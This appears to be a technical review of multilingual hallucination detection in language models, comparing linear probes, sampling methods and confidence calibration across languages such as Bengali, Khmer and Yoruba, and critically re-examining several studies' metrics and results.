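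For a developer with no Bengali labels, the best detection method seems to depend on the task. On questions about capitals, SelfCheckGPT (0.66) and semantic entropy (0.61) beat the English-trained probe (0.53), and on questions about official languages they lead by 0.66 to 0.54. On science questions the probe is better, at 0.61 against 0.54 and 0.56 for the two sampling methods. Datta and colleagues' conclusion that probes outperform sampling therefore doesn't extend to recall questions in a language without labels.

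### Measuring the loss from chance level

To compare the two kinds of loss, Datta and colleagues introduce the Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio, or TPHR. For a language $L$,

$$\text{TPHR}(L) = \log_{10}\left(\frac{|\text{Accuracy}(EN) - \text{Accuracy}(L)|}{|\text{AUROC}(EN) - \text{AUROC}(L)|}\right)$$

Accuracy and AUROC both run from 0 to 100 here. A TPHR of 0 means that they changed by the same number of points, and a TPHR of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC.

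Llama 70B's accuracy on capitals falls 49 points, from 86 in English to 37 in Bengali, while the probe's AUROC falls 11 points, from 80 to 69. The drop in accuracy is about 4.5 times the drop in AUROC, and the TPHR is 0.65, so the probe looks far more stable than the model.

But a model that knows no capitals scores close to 0 on accuracy, while a detector with no information scores an AUROC of 50. The detector is 30 points above chance in English and 19 in Bengali, a loss of 37%, while the model loses 57% of its accuracy. The model's loss is still larger, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of the 4.5 in raw points. In Hindi, the detector's advantage disappears. Accuracy drops from 86 to 44 and AUROC from 80 to 65, so the model and the detector each lose about half of what they had in English, although the TPHR is still 0.45.

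TPHR also ignores the direction of a change. On official languages in German, Llama 70B's accuracy falls by 6 points and the probe's AUROC rises by 6, which gives a TPHR of 0, the same as if both had fallen by 6. TPHR also becomes very unstable when AUROC hardly changes. For Mistral 24B on capitals in Bengali, a 51-point fall in accuracy and a 1-point change in AUROC give a TPHR of 1.71. A 3-point change in AUROC would give 1.23, and the standard errors for these AUROCs are about 2 points.

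When performance is measured from chance level, the averages still support Datta and colleagues on recall tasks. In Bengali, the models keep 36 to 38% of their English accuracy on these tasks, while the probe keeps 83 to 97% of its above-chance performance. On the multiple-choice tasks, the probe loses about as much as the models do. With the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four options subtracted, the models keep 47% of their English accuracy on science and 41% on the humanities. The probe keeps 53% and 41% of its above-chance performance.

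Lucky guesses may cause much of that loss. Suppose a model can answer 23% of the questions and picks answers to the rest at random. It would get 42% right, the average for Bengali, but nearly half of its right answers would be luck. Even a detector that perfectly identified the random answers could reach an AUROC of only about 0.77. At the English accuracy of 61% in science, the same calculation gives 0.89. The actual AUROCs are 0.66 for Bengali and 0.80 for English, a similar difference. In the extreme case, Mistral 7B's accuracy in Bengali is no better than guessing, at 23% on science and 26% on the humanities. The probe scores 0.52 and 0.51 there, and no detector could be expected to do much better.

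The signal itself may therefore weaken less than the multiple-choice scores indicate. But the detector still misses more wrong answers to Bengali science questions, which is a problem for anyone who needs to filter them out.

### Why the probe might hold up on recall

Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is an easier task than answering. Text in a low-resource language splits into more tokens, many of them rare, so the model has a harder choice at each step, while the probe always chooses between two labels. As evidence, they report that for Mistral 24B on countries, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first answer token rises from 0.30 in English to 1.05 in Urdu, while the entropy of the probe's label probabilities rises only from 0.30 to 0.34.

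This comparison is weak evidence. With two labels, entropy cannot exceed 0.69, so the probe's entropy had little room to rise. Low entropy also shows only that the probe's predictions are confident, not that they are correct. On capitals, the entropy of Mistral 24B's probe rises from 0.21 in English to 0.48 in Bengali, yet its AUROC barely changes. Choosing between two labels also can't be enough to make a detector stable, because the English-trained probe does the same and fails in Urdu.

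Alternatively, the probe may predict errors from the question itself. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested this in English with a classifier that had no access to the model's activations. It used a vector of the question from a sentence encoder with just 22.7 million parameters. On ParaRel, a set of facts in 31 domains, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 in predicting whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, compared with 0.89 for a probe on Llama's own activations.

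One reason is that answers to some kinds of question are nearly always marked wrong. ParaRel, for example, accepts "physics" but not "mathematics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he worked in both. A classifier can learn to predict an error whenever a question asks about someone's field. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different domains, the question-only score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70.

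Datta and colleagues' recall tasks avoid that shortcut because each probe is given only one kind of question, but other shortcuts could remain. For example, the capitals task mixes American counties with other kinds of region, and if models usually fail on counties, a probe could learn the word for "county" in each language. This shortcut would work as well in Bengali as in English, even if the model's own signal were weaker in Bengali. Training a classifier on only the question text in each language would show how much of the AUROC such shortcuts explain.

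Sampling methods can't learn shortcuts from labels because they don't use any, so comparing them with the probe gives a hint about whether the probe relies on shortcuts. On capitals in Bengali, semantic entropy keeps 52% of its English skill and SelfCheckGPT 67%, compared with 83% for the probe. The probe's smaller drop could come from shortcuts, but it could also come from training a detector on each language.

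Accuracy is also misleading when a model gets almost every answer wrong. Mistral 7B answers only 5% of the Bengali country questions correctly, so a detector that calls every answer wrong would be right 95% of the time. The probe's 96% accuracy in Bengali is therefore weak evidence that it can detect hallucinations, even though it is well above the probe's 81% in English. AUROC doesn't reward calling every answer wrong, but it is less precise when right answers are rare. A test set of 500 Bengali questions would contain only about 25 right answers, and the standard error across 20 repeated runs is 0.054, compared with 0.014 in English.

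The errors in Bengali may also be easier to detect. If a model gets a Bengali question wrong because it doesn't recognise the place's name in Bengali script, that would be the kind of error Cheang and colleagues' probes caught most easily. The few right answers would mostly concern famous places, so a familiarity signal could separate right answers from wrong ones well. AUROC could then stay high even if the probe had become worse at catching the harder errors. Comparing the two languages only on places that the model recognises in both would test this.

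### MultiHaluDet in French, Bengali and Amharic

A more elaborate detector shows a clearer decline in performance as languages have less training data. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate two English question-and-answer datasets into French, Bengali and Amharic. They checked 100 translations per language from each dataset and found 96% accurate.

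The method passes each question and a candidate answer through Mistral 7B or Llama 2 7B, without changing the model's weights. It collects summary statistics from 32 layers, including the size and spread of the activations and how many are close to zero. A small transformer network then processes these statistics to detect patterns in how they change from layer to layer. Six standard classifiers use the network's output to predict whether the answer is false, and a final step combines their predictions.

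The table shows AUROCs for Mistral 7B on HaluEval and TriviaQA, and the share of the English AUROC's margin above chance that remains in each language.

| Language | HaluEval | Skill kept | TriviaQA | Skill kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 100% | 0.983 | 100% |
| French | 0.962 | 95% | 0.955 | 94% |
| Bengali | 0.891 | 81% | 0.876 | 78% |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 59% | 0.758 | 53% |

Llama 2's scores are within 0.025 of these. The best of the earlier methods that Alvi and colleagues tested scored only 0.62 on HaluEval in Amharic. They attribute the decline to the models themselves, which have seen little Amharic and have poorer internal representations of it.

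The Bengali scores are higher than most of Datta and colleagues', but the two studies measure different things. Datta and colleagues' probe predicts whether a model's own answer is right, while MultiHaluDet judges answers the model didn't write. In its version of TriviaQA, the right answers come from the original data set and the wrong ones from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A detector could therefore learn to recognise Gemma's style without measuring what Mistral knows.

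HaluEval has a similar weakness. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that invented answers in its question-answering part average 66 characters and correct ones 14, because ChatGPT wrote the invented ones on request. Length can also help detect errors in ordinary model output. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69 for answer length alone with a Llama model on three English question sets. A large difference in length would probably remain after translation, so it can't easily explain why MultiHaluDet does worse in Amharic. But it makes the near-perfect English scores a poor guide to performance on real errors.

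Detectors that check a text for errors can also be less accurate in some languages than in others. The *Multi-Hall-SA* benchmark contains passages based on government texts, with false dates, names, numbers and places added. The four models tested on it found up to 23.6% fewer of these errors in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho than in English. Because the task requires understanding the passage, the results are little evidence of whether a model's activations reflect its own knowledge.

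Alvi and colleagues describe their results as cross-lingual generalisation "without language-specific fine-tuning". That is true of Mistral and Llama 2, whose weights stay fixed, but the detector needs labelled training data. They combined the English items with all the translations and used five-fold cross-validation, training each detector on four-fifths of the data and testing it on the rest. The detector was therefore probably trained on labelled Amharic examples, though they don't state this clearly. If so, the Amharic score of 0.785 is comparable to Datta and colleagues' results from training on all languages, and a detector trained only on English might do much worse.

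## Moving a detector from one language to another

Datta and colleagues' English-trained probes did little better than guessing on recall questions in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Other researchers have moved probes between languages with much smaller losses in performance, in one case from English to Khmer. If such transfer also works on ordinary questions, a developer could build a detector for a language without labelling any data in it.

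### Why transfer might work

Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2 ranks the right answer highly in its middle layers, often in English, and switches to the language of the question only near the final layer. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) reviews many studies that found a similar division, in which layers near the input and output are more specific to one language and those in between represent meaning in a partly shared form. Researchers disagree over whether that form is close to English or belongs to no particular language, but a probe on those layers could transfer between languages in either case.

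In the simplest version of this idea, the activation for a question $q$ in language $L$ is a sum of two parts:

$$h_L(q) \approx m(q) + \ell_L$$

Here $m(q)$ depends only on the meaning and $\ell_L$ only on the language. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the score $w \cdot m(q) + w \cdot \ell_L$, so changing the language shifts every score by the same amount. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold set in English may be wrong for the new language. If the language also changes the direction that separates right from wrong answers, the ranking gets worse, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

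### Probes on eight languages

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each layer and language in several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Each probe took the activations at the last token of the question as input, and they tested it unchanged on all the other languages.

The main data set has questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. Half have a true premise, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?", and half have a false one, such as the same question about Google. People wrote the true- or false-premise counterpart of each question, and linguists checked GPT-4o's translations. A second set contrasts questions about real and invented people, places and works in five languages, and a third has true and false statements in eight. In all three, the label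 describes the text, not the model's answer. A model can detect the false premise about Google and still give the wrong date when asked about OpenAI.

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, probes transferred worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. There, a probe trained on English classified 89% of English questions correctly and 79% of Khmer ones. Chance is 50%, so the probe kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Probes transferred worst to Khmer from every training language. In a comparison averaged over languages, probes were 86.8% accurate in the language they were trained on and 84.0% accurate in the others. In Llama, transfer peaked in the middle layers, and in both model families it fell in the last layers.

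Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy when tested on English than probes trained on English did when tested on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the features separating the two classes in low-resource languages also exist in high-resource ones, but not the reverse. But the test language may matter more than the direction of transfer. If a model represents Khmer questions poorly, every probe will do badly on them, even one trained on Khmer, which then has less accuracy to lose when tested on English.

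### Aligning the activations

Xiao and colleagues tried two corrections that need no labels in the target language. Mean shift moves all the target-language activations by the difference between the two languages' averages:

$$x' = x + (\mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{target}})$$

The following made-up example has two-dimensional activations and an English probe that uses only the first coordinate. A positive value means a true premise.

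| | Activation | Language average | After mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, true premise | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | – |
| English, false premise | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | – |
| Khmer, true premise | (5, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Khmer, false premise | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| Lao, true premise | (3, 5) | (3, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Lao, false premise | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, −1) |

Without a correction, the probe classifies both Khmer questions as having true premises, because their first coordinates, 5 and 1, are both positive. The shift is (0, 1) − (3, 3) = (−3, −2), which moves the Khmer questions exactly onto the English ones. The same shift doesn't help in Lao, where true and false premises differ in the second coordinate.

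Linear projection can handle the Lao case. It takes a set of questions in both languages, with the activations as the rows of $X_s$ (source) and $X_t$ (target), and finds the matrix that best turns one into the other:

$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert X_s - X_t W \rVert_F^2 = X_t^{+} X_s, \qquad x' = xW$$

$X_t^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives a solution even when there are fewer questions than dimensions. For the two Lao questions,

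$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1/3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends (3, 5) to (2, 1) and (3, 1) to (−2, 1), and the English probe works again.

Xiao and colleagues measured mean shift in detail for English, Thai and Chinese. They computed the averages from either about 480 translated question pairs or about 7,000 unrelated questions per language.

| Layer | No correction | Shift from translated questions | Shift from unrelated questions |
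|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

Mean shift helps most in the early layers and can add little in the later ones. It adds the same amount to every score from a linear probe, so it can't change how the probe ranks questions within a language. The rise from 53% to 76% at layer 4 must therefore come entirely from moving scores across the threshold, and the probe was already ranking many of the questions correctly. Early layers seem language-specific here partly because of a simple offset.

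Across all eight languages, transferred probes still score below probes trained in the test language when mean shift is used, but linear projection nearly closes the gap. With projection, the best results for Khmer and Lao in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were 88.2% and 86.6%, using probes trained on Malay and Thai. These are the best of many combinations of layer and training language, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do slightly worse.

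The formula helps to explain why projection works so well. If the English probe has weights $v$, its score for a projected Khmer question is

$$xWv = x\,X_t^{+}(X_s v)$$

$X_s v$ lists the English probe's scores for the English versions of the questions. Multiplying it by $X_t^{+}$ gives the least-squares weights for predicting those scores from the Khmer activations. Projecting Khmer activations and then applying an English probe is therefore the same as training a new linear probe in Khmer, with the English probe's scores as labels. Xiao and colleagues call the method training-free, but it needs a few hundred translated questions and uses them much as ordinary training would.

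This may also explain why a Khmer probe did better on other languages after projection than on Khmer itself, a result the paper calls weak-to-strong generalisation. The paper suggests that projection removes noise, since it cut the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in English activations from 116 to 87. But if projection amounts to training a new probe on English activations, the new probe should do better than a Khmer probe whenever the model represents English questions more clearly than Khmer ones.

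Fine-tuning the model is another way to bring languages closer together. After Xiao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to translate questions from Khmer into English, average probe accuracy at the best layer rose by 2.3 points to 88%. In Llama, similar training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10 points. Qwen's Chinese activations also improved, although the training pairs contained no Chinese. They liken this to a self-defence reflex in the model's main languages, but didn't test that explanation.

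### Hints about false premises

A probe could help even if the model doesn't use the signal. Xiao and colleagues asked models the false-premise questions with and without a hint that the premise might be false. The table shows the percentage each model handled correctly.

| Model | English | Vietnamese | Malay | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no hint | 30.6 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
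| Qwen2.5 7B, hint | 41.5 | 44.2 | 37.4 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, no hint | 58.5 | 61.9 | 55.8 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, hint | 72.1 | 68.0 | 73.5 | 44.9 | 38.1 |

The hint helped in every language, but it helped the smaller model least in the languages where that model was weakest. The percentages are consistent with a test of 147 questions, which means the smaller model went from one right answer to three in Lao. Probes on the smaller model classify most Khmer questions correctly, but the model itself handles few false premises in Khmer, even with a hint.

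Xiao and colleagues take the gains as evidence that models underuse the information in their activations. That is plausible, but the hint also adds information, because every question in this test had a false premise. A model that treated every question as having a false premise would gain just as much. Testing the same hint on true-premise questions would show how many good answers it prevents, and giving the hint only when a probe flags a question would test the detector itself.

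### From French to five other languages

Kyriakou and colleagues' task is closer to Datta and colleagues' because its labels show whether the model answered correctly. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on two question sets. MKQA contains short, human-translated factual questions. Global-MMLU is the multiple-choice test from which Datta and colleagues took their science and humanities questions. Kyriakou and colleagues kept only the Global-MMLU questions that make sense without the options, and asked for free-form answers.

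Their probe combines all the layers and learns how much weight to give each:

$$\hat p = \sigma\Big(v^{\top}\sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, h^{(\ell)} + b\Big)$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ add up to 1, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the answer is right. The probe was trained on French and tested on Spanish, English, Polish, Russian and Japanese. With French as the training language, a close relative (Spanish) can be tested separately from the language that dominates the models' training (English).

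The table shows results averaged over the two models and two question sets, with the probe applied at the last token of the answer. "Lost" and "added" are relative to a probe trained on the test language.

| Test language | AUROC | AUROC lost | ECE | ECE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| English | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Polish | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
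| Russian | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The loss in AUROC grows roughly with distance from French. Most of the average loss in Japanese comes from Qwen3 on MKQA, where the probe lost 0.23. In the other three Japanese tests, it lost between 0.01 and 0.07. When Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probe on English instead, the average loss was 0.03 in French, 0.04 in Spanish, 0.06 in Polish, 0.07 in Russian and 0.08 in Japanese. These losses are modest compared with those in Datta and colleagues' recall tasks.

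Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration depends more on how similar the model's accuracy is in the two languages than on how close the languages are. Spanish is the closest language to French, but moving a probe from French to Spanish added nearly three times as much calibration error as moving it to English. A probe trained on a language in which the model gets 27% of answers right will tend to predict about the same share in other languages.

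That can't be the whole explanation. On MKQA, Llama got 27% of French questions right, 24% of Spanish ones and 17% of Russian ones. Yet the French probe's ECE was 0.54 in Spanish and only 0.11 in Russian. The probe still ranked Spanish answers well, with an AUROC of 0.77, so its scores were probably too high for right and wrong answers alike. An offset between the languages would have this effect. Kyriakou and colleagues scaled activations in every language using the French averages, which leaves any such offset in place. Xiao and colleagues' mean shift might remove it, but neither study tested this.

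### When the answer's own probability is enough

A transferred probe also has to outperform signals that need no transfer. Kyriakou and colleagues compared their probe with the probability of the answer, adjusted for length. Across the five unseen languages, two models and two question sets, answer probability had the higher AUROC in 12 of 20 comparisons and averaged 0.77, against 0.75 for the probe. The probe usually did better in Spanish but did worse in all four Polish comparisons.

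| AUROC in Polish | Answer probability | French-trained probe | English-trained probe | Polish-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MKQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Llama, Global-MMLU | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, MKQA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3, Global-MMLU | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Even a probe trained on Polish clearly beats answer probability in only one of the four cases, so a developer with access to token probabilities might not need a probe to filter out wrong answers in Polish. The probe is better calibrated, however. Its ECE in Polish was 0.15 to 0.36 when trained on French, compared with 0.38 to 0.58 for answer probability. The probe can also run on the last token of the question, before the model answers, but its ranking was usually worse there. In Japanese, Qwen3's score on MKQA fell to 0.57.

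### Changing only the words around the name

Brzezinka's second study used the same names in Polish and English questions, such as "Kim jest Robert Lewandowski?" and "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" Brzezinka trained a familiarity probe on questions in one language and tested it on questions in the other. The study used four Bielik models, two Gemma-4 models and the names from the first study.

When moved to the other language, the probes kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC for telling famous names from invented ones, and 92 to 100% for telling famous names from obscure ones. But their training data had included the same names in the original language. When Brzezinka tested them on new names, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100% of their AUROC, while the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74 to 93%.

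If a probe scored 0.95 in its own language, keeping 74% of that score in another would leave it at 0.70, with less than half its margin above chance. Gemma's probes may have relied partly on recognising particular names. In Bielik, the result on new names is good evidence that the familiarity signal doesn't depend on whether the question is in Polish or English.

Brzezinka's test is weaker evidence about other language pairs. Polish and English share a script, and Brzezinka left the names in Polish, so the most informative part of each question stayed the same. A Tamil question would normally have the name in Tamil script, and Bandarkar and colleagues found that changes of script make knowledge harder for models to access. The test also used only one wording per language, so it can't fully separate the effect of changing the language from the effect of changing the phrasing.

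### Why the English-trained probes failed on recall

The studies differ in so many ways that their results don't conflict directly.

| Study | Layers | Token | What the label describes | What stays the same between languages | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Best layer | End of question | The premise, name or statement | Meaning and label | English to Khmer: 89% to 79% accuracy |
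| Kyriakou and colleagues | Weighted average of all | End of answer | The model's answer | Meaning of the question | French to others: AUROC 0.02 to 0.09 lower |
| Brzezinka | Best layer | End of question | Whether the name is famous or invented | Meaning, name and label | 74 to 101% of AUROC kept |
| Datta and colleagues, recall | Final layer | First of answer | The model's answer | Meaning of the question | English to Hindi, Bengali or Urdu: AUROC 0.53 to 0.64 |

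Distance between languages can't be the main reason. Datta and colleagues' English-trained probe sometimes did little better than guessing even in German, a close relative of English. Kyriakou and colleagues' English-trained probe lost only 0.08 on average in Japanese.

The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. Xiao and colleagues showed that transfer gets worse in the last layers. When Kyriakou and colleagues removed groups of layers from their probe, transfer got worse without the middle layers and improved without some of the late ones. Datta and colleagues used only the final layer, and nobody has reported transferring a probe from an earlier layer on their recall questions, so this explanation is still untested for those questions.

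Token position also affects how well a detector transfers, but it can't fully explain the results. When Xiao and colleagues averaged activations over the whole question instead of using the last token, accuracy hardly changed in the training language but fell from 84.0% to 79.5% in the others. Kyriakou and colleagues got better ranking from the end of the answer than from the end of the question, though both transferred to some extent. Datta and colleagues found that averaging over several answer tokens helped on some tasks but not others.

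The first answer token may be a particularly poor place to probe when questions have short factual answers. If the model usually gets "Germany" right and "Georgia" wrong, a probe could learn to recognise the start of each answer. That shortcut would not work when the answers were in Bengali. This could also explain why probes transfer better on multiple-choice questions, whose answers start alike in every language. No experiment has isolated this effect, and the two kinds of task differ in other ways.

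Differences in labels probably also contribute to failed transfer. A false premise stays false in translation and an invented name stays invented, and Alvi and colleagues also carried their labels over unchanged from English. Datta and colleagues' labels instead depend on what the model answers in each language. But so do Kyriakou and colleagues', and their probes still transferred, so a change in labels isn't enough to cause failure. How answers are marked may also matter. Datta and colleagues' text matching agreed with human judgement in about 95% of English cases but 88% in other languages, where alternative spellings often caused the disagreement. Unlike a probe trained in English, one trained in Bengali can learn which correct Bengali answers tend to be marked wrong.

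Datta and colleagues didn't test their explanation that right and wrong answers separate differently in each language. Alansari and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in English and Arabic. Their features summarise how activations, attention and token probabilities change as the model answers. They rescaled each feature separately in each language so that it had the same average and spread in both. Transfer from English still failed for SILMA, an Arabic-focused model built on Gemma 2, and an Arabic-trained detector did no better in English, scoring 0.44. The same kind of detector scored 0.70 and 0.79 when trained and tested in the same language. In this model at least, a shift in the features' averages doesn't fully explain the failure. Transfer was also uneven in Aya, a multilingual model, where an English-trained detector scored 0.73 in Arabic but an Arabic-trained one scored only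 0.57 in English.

Mean shift is therefore unlikely to fix Datta and colleagues' probes. It can even make them worse when the model is much less accurate in one language, because the averages then reflect different mixtures of right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers have an activation of 1 and wrong ones −1 in both languages, so that a threshold of 0 already works. On questions about capitals, the models got 77% right in English and 28% in Bengali, so the average activations would be 0.54 and −0.44. Mean shift would add 0.98 to every Bengali activation and move the wrong answers to −0.02, almost on the threshold. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem because half their questions had false premises in every language.

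Linear projection can change the ranking, but it makes a Bengali question's representation resemble that of its English version, so an English probe would tend to predict whether the model can answer in English. For example, it might predict success on a Bengali question about the capital of Irion County, which Llama 3.3 70B answers correctly in English but incorrectly in Bengali.

A direct test would use Datta and colleagues' recall questions to train probes in one language and test them in another, at every layer and several token positions, with and without alignment. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses a similar design for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It trains probes on ordinary Hindi or English at each layer and position, then applies them to the mixed text at the same layer and position. Doing this with Bengali recall questions would show whether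 the English-trained probes failed because of where Datta and colleagues placed them or because the signal differs between the languages.

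## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy outside English

The confidence of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is close to its accuracy on English multiple-choice questions, with an expected calibration error of 4.6%, but that error averages 23.1% across 14 other languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this gap in a study of eight model families and more than 100 languages. The gap matters most for systems that accept or reject answers at a fixed confidence cut-off.

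### Eight model families

The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. MMMLU contains exam questions on many subjects in 15 languages, and Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 per language. Belebele tests understanding of short passages in 122 language varieties, with 400 questions each. People translated the questions in both sets. Every question has four options, and a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the option letter it chooses. These are the results on MMMLU.

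| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
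| Olmo 3 7B | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

All eight models are better in English at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and all but Olmo 3 are also better calibrated in English. But for Phi-4, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, the confidence intervals for ECE in English and in the other languages overlap.

The direction of the error differs between models. Llama is underconfident outside English, with an average confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%. Aya, which was built for many languages, is overconfident in every language, including English, with an average confidence of 76.9% and an accuracy of 48.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to Llama's developers concentrating on English in the later stages of training, while Aya's developers worked on language coverage and paid less attention to calibration. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

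The comparison between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 is somewhat better controlled, since both come from Alibaba. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages, and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 119. The gap in ECE between English and the other languages shrank from 5.5 points to 1.6, but the gap in AUROC barely changed, from 0.08 to 0.09. Broader training may therefore have improved the calibration of confidence scores outside English more than how well they distinguish errors from correct answers.

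Llama may be underconfident only on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended trivia questions in Japanese, it got 18% right, and its token probabilities had an ECE of 45%. Underconfidence can account for at most 18 points of that error, because confidence can't fall below zero, so most of it must be overconfidence. On Bengali mathematics problems, it got 14% right, and the ECE was 73%. Averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, ECE was again higher in other languages than in English, at 35.4% versus 17.6% on trivia and 30.1% versus 14.7% on mathematics.

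### Low error in Yoruba

Llama's lowest ECE on MMMLU outside English is in Yoruba, one of the languages it knows least.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 61% | 4.6% | 0.80 |
| Llama, Yoruba | 27% | 8.2% | 0.58 |
| Aya, Yoruba | 26% | 30.1% | 0.61 |

In Yoruba, Llama barely beats the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its average confidence is 29%, which is close to its accuracy, but its confidence scores hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Aya is about as inaccurate and ranks its answers slightly better, yet its ECE is almost four times as high because it is more confident. On Belebele, Llama's ECE is also lower in Lao (2.1%) than in English (4.0%) or Polish (6.3%), but its AUROC is 0.60 in Lao and 0.79 in Polish, so the Polish scores are far more useful for filtering out errors.

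Kyriakou and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the question and bases its confidence only on the model's accuracy on the training questions. With Qwen3 8B, the baseline's average ECE was 4% on one question set and 6% on the other, although its AUROC was exactly 0.5. Their French-trained probe had higher ECEs in French, at 12% and 16%, but also higher AUROCs, at 0.82 and 0.78. A low ECE in a low-resource language may therefore mean only that the model's confidence is always low and its answers are usually wrong.

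### Probability outside the four options

A model can put probability on any token in its vocabulary, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D need not add up to 1. Suppose Llama gives them 0.24, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03 on a Japanese question, and the remaining 0.60 goes to other tokens, such as a space or the start of a Japanese word. Dividing the four probabilities by their sum, 0.40, raises the highest from 0.24 to 0.60. Llama gets 43% of the Japanese questions right, so if these numbers were typical, it would look underconfident before this renormalisation and overconfident after it.

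Zhou and colleagues describe their main scores as normalised over the four option letters, but their numbers are inconsistent with this. The largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 25%, yet Llama's average confidence is 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. On Belebele, Llama answers only 4% of Khmer questions and 0.2% of Armenian questions correctly. Since guessing would give 25%, the model's top token was probably often not an option letter, so these scores are a poor measure of its knowledge of Khmer.

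The gap also appears in a smaller test that does normalise over the options, by computing the probability of each option's full text and rescaling the four results to add up to 1. Llama's ECE was 20.1% in English and 27.0% in other languages, a gap of 6.9 points, compared with 18.5 in the main test. In a third version, where the model wrote out its choice, the gap was 5.5 points. These gaps aren't cleanly comparable with the main result, because both tests used only 200 questions per language and Llama's English accuracy fell from 61% to about 40%. Rescaling the letter probabilities from the main test would show how much of the original gap comes from the other tokens.

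Llama's Chinese results are also hard to reconcile. Its average confidence and accuracy are almost equal, at 23.2% and 23.1%, but its ECE is 41.9%. With equal averages, an error that large would require the model to be most confident when wrong, which would put AUROC far below the reported 0.51. Calibration does seem worse outside English, but the fivefold difference for Llama is probably an overestimate.

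### Reading confidence from earlier layers

Most methods take confidence from a model's last layer. Zhou and colleagues also used the logit lens to read a confidence from each earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell), \qquad \text{Conf}_\ell(x) = [p_\ell]_{\hat y_L}$$

Here $W$ is the model's output step, $h_\ell$ the activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y_L$ the answer from the last layer, $L$. Only the confidence comes from layer $\ell$. If the model answers B, for example, the confidence at layer 29 is the probability layer 29 assigns to B.

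Llama's calibration improves through the last of its 32 layers in English, but in most other languages it peaks at layer 24 or later and then worsens. Using layer 29 instead of the last layer reduces expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 13 points in German and 16 in Hindi. The same pattern appears in the other model families and in Llama 3.1 70B.

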